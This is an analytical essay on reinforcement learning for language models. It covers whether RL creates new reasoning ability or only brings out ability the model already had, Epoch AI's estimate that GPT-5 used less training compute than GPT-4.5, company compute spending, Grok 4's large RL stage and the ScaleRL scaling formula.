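Newer experiments also suggest that RL brings out ability the model already had. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identifies 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. *What Broke & Why* reports another crossover on a 14-billion-parameter model, where pass@1 rose by 2.1 points and pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. The fall in pass@64 is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is a difference of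 one problem, from 20 to 19 out of 30.

If RL only makes a base model's likely answers likelier, a better way of sampling from the base model should achieve the same result without RL. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) tested a method that favors whole answers to which the base model gives a high probability. With no training, it roughly matched an RL-trained model when each had one attempt at a problem. But *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes a replication on three models in which the method added only 2.35 to 3.50 points on a mathematics test, and RL still scored about 8 to 12 points higher. According to *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026), this kind of sampling beats simpler methods only when the base model already suits the task. RL also uses information about which answers were right, which sampling doesn't have.

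### Were the base models guessing?

Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guessing would have a 64% chance of producing the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts, and a model that partly solves the problem can guess better than that. A high pass@1,024 on AIME could therefore partly reflect lucky guesses.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an answer as correct only if its chain of thought was correct too. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with an RL-trained version, and used an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model to check each chain several times. The base model caught up as before when only final answers counted, but the RL-trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025, at every k up to 1,024, when the reasoning also had to be correct. AIME 2025 is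 the better test because it took place after the base model's training data ended.

The advantage didn't extend to every test. The base model could soon find properly reasoned solutions on two easier sets, and RL brought no improvement on Minerva. The result also depends on a small model's ability to judge competition mathematics. Wen and colleagues checked some of its judgments by hand, but it is itself a reasoning model and may still favor chains of thought written in that style.

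Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and read the successful chains for the hardest problems. On school arithmetic, the base model produced at least one valid chain for 24 of the 25 problems it rarely solved. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, the figure was 5 out of 6, with one more unclear. That is a very small sample. Their programming results are stronger evidence, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck, and the base model caught up there too. Guessing probably explains some of the crossover on AIME, but not the whole pattern.

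### Longer training

Another objection is that these experiments used too little RL. The 450-step run generated about 460,000 answers, less than a tenth of R1-Zero's 5.3 million, and trained a far smaller model. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more RL would change the result.

ProRL, a 2025 project by researchers at NVIDIA and elsewhere, tested longer RL training. According to Wen and colleagues, its developers suspected that earlier experiments had stayed within one subject and stopped before the model had explored enough. They started from DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model and used a version of GRPO modified to keep the model's answers varied, periodically replacing the reference copy that limits how far the model can drift. They reported that the trained model solved problems the starting model never did, especially puzzles that the starting model was bad at.

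Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, then tested the released ProRL models on 3,404 questions with far more attempts, mostly between 1,024 and 8,192 per question. Four of the researchers had also worked on ProRL. The second ProRL model solved 48 questions that the starting model hadn't, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved.

The effect of RL varied by task. On a hard version of graph coloring, in which neighboring points must get different colors, ProRL's first model got 96% right with one attempt and the starting model 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, the ProRL model scored 28% to the starting model's 4% with one attempt, but it fell behind, 30% to 40%, with 1,024 attempts. On three other kinds of puzzle, it was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested.

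Some of these gains and losses are due to chance. If a model solves a question once in 4,096 attempts on average, it will fail all 4,096 attempts about 37% of the time. But chance alone is unlikely to produce nearly four losses for every gain. ProRL's claim therefore holds for some tasks, but the overall results support Yue and colleagues.

The losses may matter less for larger models. The second ProRL model could no longer solve about 7% of the questions its starting model could, compared with only about 1% for two RL-trained models with 14 billion parameters. Those two learned to solve 8 and 16 new questions, though their starting models had left over 450 unsolved. None of these experiments involves a frontier model, because the leading companies don't release their base models.

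### Problems the starting model never solved

The clearest case of RL adding an ability comes from puzzles in a programming language that no model could have seen in pretraining. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) adapted the language from Manufactoria, an old computer game in which players build factories that sort robots. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

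Ordinary GRPO didn't improve the model, because every attempt failed. The researchers therefore first rewarded programs for the share of tests they passed. This soon stalled too, but it enabled the model to write a program that passed every test on rare occasions. They then switched to a pass-or-fail reward. For about 450 steps the model still succeeded less than 1% of the time, and then its success rate rose sharply to nearly 100%.

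This disproves the claim that RL can never take a model beyond what it could find in a realistic number of attempts, but it doesn't show that RL usually does so. The training covered one narrow family of puzzles and needed a reward for partial success. In related experiments on simulating bouncing balls, the trained models coped with harder problems and new combinations of familiar ones, but did badly when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

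Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, studied when RL adds to a model's abilities. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on artificial arithmetic problems, so they knew what the models had seen. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. On these, RL improved pass@1 but never pass@128. The base model could sometimes solve problems with 11 to 14 operations, and almost never those with 15 to 20. Running RL on the problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 on both groups, by as much as 42%.

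Whether RL worked still depended on the pretraining data. When the researchers put the problems in a different kind of story, RL failed if that kind of story made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, and worked if it made up 1%. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) similarly concludes that RL helped only models that could already succeed some of the time. It calls the question of whether RL creates new abilities ill-posed, because the answer depends on what the base model can do.

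*CurveRL* (2026) suggests that the usual training methods partly cause the narrowing. Its method changes how much weight each problem gets in training. On five mathematics tests, two small Qwen models trained this way beat their base models at every k in nine of ten comparisons, while ordinary GRPO lost coverage.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used a stronger model as a teacher. In each of three rounds, they found problems at the edge of what the student model could solve in 256 attempts, trained it on the teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then ran RL. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this raised pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, by an average of 9.8 points, while plain RL lowered it by 0.5 points. The starting models could evidently learn more,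 but they didn't find the missing methods through plain RL.

RL might add more ability when a model has to act in several steps. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, a model must look up the director's name and then search for that person. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on such searches. Out of 100 questions, the trained model solved 5 that the starting model had failed in 64 attempts, and failed 1 that the starting model had solved. They present this as a real expansion of ability, but on mathematics, where they expected no effect, the model gained 3 questions and lost 3, so differences of this size can easily be chance. Their comparison with supervised fine-tuning is more convincing. The RL-trained model solved 9 questions that the fine-tuned one couldn't, and the reverse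 happened once.

### Does pretraining set a ceiling?

Even if RL only brings out ability, progress through RL will not necessarily stop when it has brought out everything pretraining put in. If RL adds ability, further progress may still require better base models.

A base model can in principle produce any solution, because it gives every possible text some probability. Saying that it could already solve a problem before RL therefore means only that it succeeds within some number of attempts. Suppose a model solves a problem once in a million tries, and each try costs 10 cents. A success then costs $100,000 on average, and someone has to recognize it among the failures. If RL raises the chance to 50%, a success costs 20 cents on average, which is a new ability for anyone using the model.

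However, ordinary RL couldn't produce that improvement directly, because with 16 answers per group, only about one group in 62,500 would contain a success. The model first needs something easier to learn from, such as Sun and colleagues' partial rewards. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reports that a model can also improve by practicing on easier problems and applying what it learns to the harder ones.

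Better reliability on small steps can have the same effect. If a task takes 20 steps and the model gets each right half the time, it completes the task about once in a million attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time. RL could therefore make long tasks possible for the first time even if it only improves steps the model already knows. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) supports this view with theory and experiments, and *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) adds that the model must have learned the basic skills first.

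For factual recall, pretraining does seem to limit what RL can achieve. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) finds that RL makes rarely recalled facts much easier to retrieve, but that the gap between the trained and original models shrinks when both get 256 attempts. RL improved access to stored facts but added few new ones, which fits R1's small gain on SimpleQA.

RL could still improve reasoning greatly even if it never enabled a model to solve problems its base model couldn't. After 150 steps of RL, Yue and colleagues' model solved 25% of the test problems in one attempt, while its base model could solve 69% within 256 attempts. Where RL did enable a model to solve new problems, it relied on skills from pretraining, on a teacher or on carefully chosen rewards.

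### Open problems in mathematics

In 2026, AI systems solved several famous open problems in mathematics. The proofs were new, so the models can't have remembered them from pretraining. But a new proof may combine known steps, and a base model might have produced the same combination in a small fraction of its attempts. The systems also had better base models than their predecessors and used a lot of test-time compute, so their success doesn't show how much RL contributed. A direct test would give the base model the same number of attempts and the same means of checking proofs, but only the companies that built the systems could run it.

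In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on a smaller scale. They continued RL on gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, using one unsolved problem at a time and generating 25,600 answers for about $500. The control was the best of 25,600 answers from the same model without further training. Each problem needs only one good solution, so average accuracy hardly matters.

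| Problem | Best human result | Best of 25,600 answers | With RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.50973 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.9015 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| Program for an H100 chip (microseconds, lower is better) | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |

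The mathematical results are bounds on unknown constants, not complete solutions. With RL, the first two beat all earlier bounds, but the third fell short of the 0.9610 that another AI system had already reached. On the Erdős problem, repeated sampling alone also beat the previous record of 0.380924, set by an earlier AI system, but its improvement was three-eighths as large as RL's. On the chip program, the best attempt from repeated sampling ran 4.6 times slower than the best from RL.

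The RL version also had the advantage of building on its earlier solutions. A separate method that reused solutions without training the model did worse than RL on all three mathematics problems, though a length limit cut off many of its answers. So RL probably did lead the model to solutions it wouldn't have reached in the same number of attempts. Unlike a conjecture, which is either proved or not, each of these problems had a graded score, so the model could learn from small improvements long before it broke a record.

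## GPT-5: a flagship trained with less compute than its predecessor

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, less than six months after GPT-4.5. Each earlier whole-number model in the series had used about 100 times more training compute than the last. In September 2025, Epoch AI argued that GPT-5 had very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which would make it the first model in the series to use less than its predecessor. Many people saw this as confirmation that OpenAI had given up on larger pretraining runs. Epoch AI thought the drop was temporary and forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

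### The estimate and its weak points

Epoch AI's median estimate of GPT-5's training compute is near 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 2.4 times its figure for GPT-4 and roughly a quarter of what GPT-4.5 probably used. If OpenAI had kept to its old scaling rule, GPT-5 would have needed around 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining, according to Transformer, or 20 times Epoch's estimate.

OpenAI hasn't published GPT-5's size, the amount of text it trained on or the length of the training run, so any estimate must rely on indirect evidence, such as its price. OpenAI charged developers $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The output price was the same as GPT-4o's and one-fifteenth of GPT-4.5's, which suggests that GPT-5 is far smaller than GPT-4.5 and perhaps similar in size to GPT-4o.

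GPT-4o therefore provides a rough check. Epoch AI puts its training compute between 1 and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a geometric midpoint of 2.2 × 10²⁵. If GPT-5 had similar pretraining and OpenAI then used as much compute again on RL, the total would be 4.5 × 10²⁵, close to Epoch AI's median. That would have been a very large share for RL at the time. Doubling the top of GPT-4o's range instead gives 10²⁶, still below the lowest hardware-based estimate for GPT-4.5, 1.2 × 10²⁶.

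GPT-5's low price alone doesn't rule out a large training run, however. A cheap model that used 250 billion parameters per token and trained on 300 trillion tokens would have needed 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about twice as much as GPT-4.5. This is unlikely for GPT-5, because 300 trillion tokens is the estimated stock of all usable public human writing.

The comparison also depends on the figure for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's lower estimate, 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is only about 30% above the median estimate for GPT-5. Its estimate based on hardware is much higher and better supported. Epoch AI based the number of chips partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Goodyear, Arizona, and believes the run lasted from about May to September 2024. If GPT-5 used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the hardware estimate implies that GPT-4.5 used between 2.4 and 11 times as much. So GPT-4.5 very likely used more compute, but nobody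 outside OpenAI knows how much more.

### The same performance for a tenth of the pretraining

To explain the fall, Epoch AI estimates that the new reasoning methods let a developer get the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its hypothetical example, a model like GPT-4.5 costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train.

| Method | Pretraining | Post-training | Total |
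|---|---|---|---|
| Older post-training | $200 million | $2 million | $202 million |
| Reasoning training | $20 million | $2 million | $22 million |

The total falls by 89%, entirely because the pretraining run is smaller. The developer spends $2 million on post-training in both cases, but that money now improves the model much more, so less pretraining is needed.

The figures in the illustration are round numbers, not estimates of what OpenAI paid. GPT-4.5's final run probably cost about $390 million, and GPT-5's surely cost more than $22 million. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the rate assumed earlier for GPT-4.5, 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 35 million H100-hours, or $70 million at the usual rental price of $2 an hour. RL would raise the cost somewhat, because generating text uses chips less efficiently. GPT-5's final run was therefore probably several times cheaper than GPT-4.5's,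 but not nine times, presumably because OpenAI spent far more on post-training than the illustration allows.

The factor of ten is also an average, and the actual figure varies widely between benchmarks. Epoch AI calls it a rough estimate from limited data. On a test where reasoning training replaces only a threefold increase in pretraining, the total in the illustration would be $69 million instead of $22 million. On factual recall, where o3-mini and R1 did far worse than GPT-4.5, there might be hardly any saving. Epoch AI says GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on "many useful tasks like coding and search", the tasks OpenAI's customers were paying for.

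### Why OpenAI didn't train GPT-4.5 to reason

OpenAI built GPT-5 on a smaller model than GPT-4.5, even though it already had GPT-4.5 and knew how to train reasoning models. If a larger pretraining run and reasoning training both improve a model, OpenAI had good reason to combine them. Epoch AI's explanation is that doing both would have taken too long or used too much compute for experiments.

OpenAI was short on time because Anthropic's models had consistently beaten its own at coding, which threatened its revenue, and because people had been expecting a model called GPT-5 since as early as November 2023. Another pretraining run would have taken months to finish before RL could begin.

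Experiments were the other constraint. RL on a new model requires many trial runs, and the model has to write out its attempts in each one, which is slower and more expensive with a larger model. DeepSeek's R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers during training. If each had 10,000 tokens, they would cost $530,000 at GPT-5's price and $8 million at GPT-4.5's. OpenAI's own costs are lower than its prices, but the ratio roughly indicates how many more experiments it could run on the smaller model.

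OpenAI may not have been able to scale up RL quickly enough to train the smaller model with as much compute as GPT-4.5. In Epoch AI's illustration, matching GPT-4.5's compute would leave $182 million for post-training, 91 times as much as before. Spending that much on useful RL takes time, because developers have to design the tasks, build the software in which the model works on them and make sure that the checks reward real success. One estimate that Epoch AI cites has RL compute growing tenfold every four months, partly limited by how fast developers can build these environments. Even at that rate, a 91-fold increase would take about eight months.

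OpenAI had too few chips to follow the old hundredfold rule. Transformer reports that a run 100 times as large as GPT-4's would have needed around 800,000 H100s to finish in the same time, and OpenAI had only about 500,000 chips.

Epoch AI is less sure that serving costs mattered, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then distilled it into a smaller one that was fast and cheap to run. Distillation works well, as DeepSeek showed, but it only removes the cost of serving the large model. OpenAI would still have had to train that model to reason first, which is the slow and expensive part. OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on serving in 2024, and its spending in 2025 suggests roughly $8 billion for that year. Such rapid growth is a strong reason to build its main product on a small model, so serving costs may have mattered more than Epoch AI allowed.

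OpenAI hasn't confirmed any of this. The explanation is plausible because it doesn't require anyone at the company to have made a mistake, and it fits the earlier evidence that GPT-4.5 improved about as much as expected from its compute. If it's right, GPT-5 is poor evidence that pretraining had stopped working, because OpenAI chose the smaller model under a deadline and a larger model with the same RL might well have been better.

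### One training run and the whole research budget

OpenAI's total research compute kept growing even though the compute in its final training run fell. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, based on documents OpenAI showed investors that September. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the full research cost $2 billion. If it was spread over four years, the full cost would be $4 billion and the total $7 billion. The projection for 2025, about $9 billion, is higher than either total.

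GPT-4.5's final run took about 8% of the 2024 budget. If GPT-5's took $70 million, that was less than 1% of the 2025 budget. Even if it cost three times as much, its share was only a little over 2%. The rest of the budget paid for experiments, failed runs, other products such as video models, and models that OpenAI hadn't yet released. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) says that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research instead of final runs, and that other companies show the same pattern.

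OpenAI has disclosed how much electrical power its chips use, which lets Epoch AI estimate their total computing capacity in units of one H100.

| End of year | Power | Capacity, in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | 103,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | 386,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 gigawatts | 1,743,000 |

OpenAI's capacity grew about 17-fold in two years. In 2025 the company used roughly half for research and training and half to serve its products, whereas research had taken a larger share in 2024. Half of the capacity at the end of 2025 was about 870,000 H100s. At the same useful speed as before, those chips could do 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 40 hours and repeat GPT-4.5's training in about a week. OpenAI couldn't easily put them all on a single job, because they were in different places and many were in use for other research. But by then a shortage of chips no longer prevented another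 run of GPT-4.5's size.

The next data centers allow far larger training runs. Lee expects that by the end of 2027, one Microsoft site in Wisconsin will be able to complete more than 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month. If OpenAI used all of that capacity for a single month-long run, the run would use about 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, over 20 times what GPT-4.5 probably used.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic spend

OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. This implies that it spent about $17 billion in 2025. Half of that is a little over $8 billion, close to the $9 billion OpenAI had projected for research compute.

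OpenAI's accounts for 2025 show a larger figure, but it covers more than compute. The company spent about $34 billion in total, including roughly $19 billion on research and development, according to audited figures reported by the Financial Times and quoted in The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). The research and development figure includes researchers' pay, which is very high at OpenAI. Revenue that year was about $13 billion.

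OpenAI's long-term compute plans have also grown. In February 2026 it gave investors a target of around $600 billion for future compute spending, and by July the figure in its investor presentation was $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*).

Anthropic's compute spending started from a much lower level than OpenAI's and is catching up. It was $433 million in 2023 and had reached a rate of close to $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the growth of OpenAI's spending at about threefold a year. Two reports on Anthropic's plans to go public support the figure of nearly $10 billion for the third quarter. Revenue that quarter was $17 billion (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), and compute took 58% of it, or $9.9 billion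 (Dina 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*). For comparison, Anthropic's projections for the whole of 2025, cited by Epoch AI, were revenue of $4.5 billion and a loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax and depreciation, which imply spending of about $9.7 billion on compute, salaries and everything else.

At the end of 2025, Anthropic had the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s, and Google DeepMind had about 1.6 million. Epoch AI's range for Google DeepMind is 1.0 to 2.5 million, so it might have had more than OpenAI.

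These totals don't separate out pretraining. A company can triple its compute spending to serve three times as many customers while training the same models as before. Research and serving are also getting harder to tell apart, because researchers now use large numbers of AI agents to write code and run experiments. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month by October 2026. This is research compute, but models use it to answer requests, and none of it goes directly into a training run.

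### More releases, smaller steps

OpenAI's release schedule changed along with its training methods. The table lists its main GPT releases and omits the o-series and smaller updates such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4.1. The compute figures after GPT-3 are estimates.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | June 2020 | 3 × 10²³ |
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | about 3 × 10²⁴ |
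| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 1–5 × 10²⁵ |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 1.2–5.7 × 10²⁶ |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁵ |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | unknown |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | unknown |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | unknown |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | unknown |

From GPT-3 to GPT-4.5, OpenAI released a new model on this list about every 14 months. After GPT-4.5, it released one every three and a half months. The gaps between whole-number versions also shrank, from 33 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4 to 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5 and 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6.

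Some of this is naming, since OpenAI also updated GPT-4 several times and could have given those updates version numbers. But post-training does make frequent releases easier, because a developer can train an existing base model on new tasks and release the result without waiting for another pretraining run. OpenAI rarely says which models share a base. *GPT 6* quotes its president, Greg Brockman, describing GPT-5.5 before its release "as a new base, as a new pre-train". His remark suggests that at least some releases between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 reused an existing base.

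Training compute no longer grows a hundredfold with each GPT generation, regardless of how much GPT-6 used. GPT-5 used about 2.4 times as much as GPT-4. If compute had grown a hundredfold with each generation after GPT-4, GPT-6 would have used 2.1 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The 870,000 H100s that OpenAI had for research at the end of 2025 would take 19 years to do that much computation. Even if OpenAI had quadrupled its capacity by the time it trained GPT-6 and used every chip it had, the run would have taken more than two years.

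GPT-5 was trained with less compute than its predecessor, so OpenAI's version numbers are not a reliable guide to compute. Some people expected GPT-5 to improve on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, but that expectation assumed a larger training run that OpenAI never did. The disappointment with GPT-5 therefore doesn't show that such a run would have failed.

### Was the forecast about GPT-6 right?

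Epoch AI's explanation for GPT-5 led it to expect that within about a year, RL would use so much of the training compute that increasing RL further would require much larger runs. OpenAI was also about to get many more chips.

The prediction about chips came true. When Epoch AI made the forecast, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "well over 1 million GPUs" by the end of 2025, though Epoch AI suspected that many would be older chips. Its later estimate, adjusted for chip quality, was the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s (range 1.25 to 2.2 million).

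OpenAI hasn't published GPT-6's training compute. The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, credits years of research and large investments in pretraining, RL and alignment, which could describe almost any flagship. An OpenAI page for developers lists the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which it has no training text, as April 30, 2026. That is a week after OpenAI released GPT-5.5, so OpenAI must have trained GPT-6 on newer text rather than only adding more RL to GPT-5.5's base model.

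That could mean a completely new pretraining run or a shorter one that continued from an existing base model, which would cost far less. Four months passed between the cutoff and the release on September 3. With 870,000 H100s, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take 33 days, leaving time for RL and safety testing. The schedule is therefore compatible with either a run several times larger than GPT-4.5's or a much smaller one.

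The forecast can't be confirmed, but it is probably right. OpenAI had perhaps ten times as much computing power as when it trained GPT-4.5, and a larger run would have used only a small part of that power. Cotra and Denain's estimate that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster since early 2026 also supports the forecast, though better data and methods could have contributed. The main reason for doubt, which Epoch AI gave at the time, is that OpenAI might have had enough chips for a larger run but still lacked enough good training text and good RL tasks.

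GPT-5.5 makes Epoch AI's prediction even harder to judge. The prediction was about OpenAI's "next flagship model", which Epoch assumed would be called GPT-6. But OpenAI first trained a new base model for GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.5 may already have used more training compute than GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI predicted only that total compute for the final run would rise, and noted that the increase could come from more pretraining or more RL. Confirming the forecast would therefore not show how the extra compute was used. If OpenAI had kept pretraining at GPT-5's level and spent 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP on RL, GPT-6 would have used more compute than GPT-4.5 probably did, without a return to larger pretraining runs.

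## Grok 4, ScaleRL and the limits of scaling reinforcement learning

In July 2025, a month before OpenAI released GPT-5, Elon Musk's AI company xAI launched Grok 4, a model with an unusually large RL stage. xAI said it had used ten times as much compute for RL as it had for Grok 3, as Palazzolo reported in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. A chart at the launch, which had no numbers, showed the same amount of pretraining for both models and about as much RL as pretraining for Grok 4. TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier posting record benchmark scores* (2025) calls the equal split a first in the industry.

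If pretraining took 100 units of compute, Grok 3 had about 10 units of RL and Grok 4 had 100, so total compute rose by about 80%, from 110 units to 200. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* reports that training Grok 4 took more than ten times as much processing power as training the previous version, but this probably applies the tenfold increase in RL compute to the whole run. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours. If half of those hours went to RL, Grok 4's RL used about 1,200 times as many chip-hours as R1-Zero's.

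Grok 4 scored 44.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in many subjects, while the next best model scored 26.9%. It also scored 88% on GPQA, 11 points more than o1. But the 44.4% is probably the score of Grok 4 Heavy using tools such as web search. Grok 4 Heavy runs several copies of the model in parallel and compares their answers. xAI had also trained Grok 4 to use tools, which it hadn't done with Grok 3. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *xAI Launches Grok 4 to Enhance Reasoning and Multimodal Understanding*, xAI also had much more training data with checkable answers and had made training six times as efficient. So nobody outside xAI can tell how much of Grok 4's lead came from the tenfold increase in RL compute.

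Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, went further with its coding model Composer 1.5. *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that the company made the model by scaling RL 20 times further on the same base model as Composer 1, and that the compute for post-training "even surpasses the amount used to pretrain the base model". Post-training can include more than RL, so RL alone may not have exceeded pretraining, though it presumably took most of the post-training compute. Cursor also doesn't name the base model, whose pretraining run may have been small and so easier to exceed. On Cursor's internal coding benchmark, the score kept climbing as RL grew, with the largest gains on hard problems.

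If Composer 1.5's post-training was nearly all RL and used about as much compute as pretraining, then Composer 1's RL used about 5% as much compute as pretraining, much like R1's. Cursor could therefore increase RL compute twentyfold while slightly less than doubling total training compute. Another twentyfold increase would raise the total about tenfold.

### The arithmetic of catching up

The table keeps pretraining at 100 units and increases RL tenfold at each step.

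| RL compute | Total compute | Total compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | – |
| 10 | 110 | 1.09 times |
| 100 | 200 | 1.8 times |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 5.5 times |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | 9.2 times |

The first two steps multiply RL by 100 but only double the total cost, while the next two multiply RL by 100 again and the total cost by 50. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training run cost $490 million. If half of that was for RL, ten times as much RL would have added $2.2 billion, and a further tenfold increase would have added another $22 billion.

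Total training compute also limits how fast RL can grow. One estimate had RL compute growing tenfold every four months in 2025, which is possible only while RL is a small share of the total. Once RL uses half the compute, it can't grow faster than the total for long. The electrical power used by OpenAI's chips grew about threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that their computing capacity grew about fourfold a year, since newer chips do more with the same power. If OpenAI's training runs grew at either rate, the next tenfold increase in RL compute would take over a year.

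Companies can still scale up RL despite these limits, but they have to ask how much another tenfold increase in compute will improve their models, as they already did with pretraining.

### A formula for RL

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) tried to make the results of scaling RL predictable in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. The study, done mostly at Meta, used over 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, including 100,000 for its longest run. That is a lot for published research. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the RL stage of Olmo 3.1 Think, an open model from late 2025, took four weeks on 200 GPUs, which is about 134,000 GPU-hours. Even if a GB200 does the work of two and a half H100s, Grok 4's RL used about 500 times as much compute as the study's longest run.

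Most of the experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters and a set of 53,000 mathematics problems with checkable answers. The researchers held back 1,000 of the problems. Every 100 training steps, they had the model try each of these 16 times and recorded its average pass rate. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the results:

pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the RL compute used so far and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, the pass rate the curve approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model reaches half of its total gain. B is the efficiency exponent, which sets how steeply the curve rises. Going from 10% of the total gain to 90% takes 81^(1/B) times the compute, or 81 times if B is 1 and 9 times if B is 2.

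Khatri and colleagues modeled pass rate with an S-curve, which levels off, because a pass rate can't exceed 100% and because the S-curve gave more stable fits than a power law. The pretraining laws predict loss instead, so they have no plateau in pass rate.

A method that does better at first can end up worse. The table compares two imaginary methods that both start at 20% and have a B of 2.

| GPU-hours | Ceiling 60%, midpoint 2,000 hours | Ceiling 70%, midpoint 6,000 hours |
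|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 28% | 21% |
| 2,000 | 40% | 25% |
| 4,000 | 52% | 35% |
| 8,000 | 58% | 52% |
| 16,000 | 59% | 64% |
| 32,000 | 60% | 68% |

Anyone who compared these methods at 4,000 hours would choose the wrong one for a long run. Khatri and colleagues found real cases of this. Small batches of problems did better at first, but larger ones overtook them. Training with answers of up to 32,000 tokens started more slowly than training with a 14,000-token limit but ended with better performance. Fitting the curve early is supposed to reveal such cases before the money is spent.

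They combined the best choices into a method called ScaleRL, which had a ceiling of 61%, higher than the other published methods they tested, including DeepSeek's GRPO. To test the formula, they fitted it to the first 50,000 hours of the longest run and predicted the remaining 50,000. The model's results closely matched the prediction. They also used the first 16,000 hours of a run with Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, to predict its results up to 45,000 hours, and the match was again close.

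These predictions are good, but they extend only two or three times beyond the data. A frontier company would want to forecast the effect of ten or a hundred times more RL, which requires much more confidence in the formula.

### What moves the ceiling

The largest single improvement came from using more precise numbers in the model's last layer, which raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. The precision matters because, in this kind of RL, some chips generate answers while others train the model. The two groups run different software, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. This distorts the ratio that determines how strongly training adjusts that token's probability.

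The choice of objective also mattered, and switching from DAPO to CISPO raised the ceiling by a large margin. GRPO and DAPO, its popular variant, stop learning from a token once its probability has moved past a limit. CISPO, which MiniMax introduced with its M1 model, caps the token's weight but still learns from it. A larger model also raised the ceiling by a large margin. Llama 4 Scout passed the 8-billion-parameter model's results with a sixth of the RL compute that model used.

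Other choices mainly affected training efficiency. One was to let the chips that generate responses keep working while the model is updated, instead of waiting for each update. The choice of how to average over tokens and scale rewards, which researchers had debated at length, made little difference to the performance ceiling.

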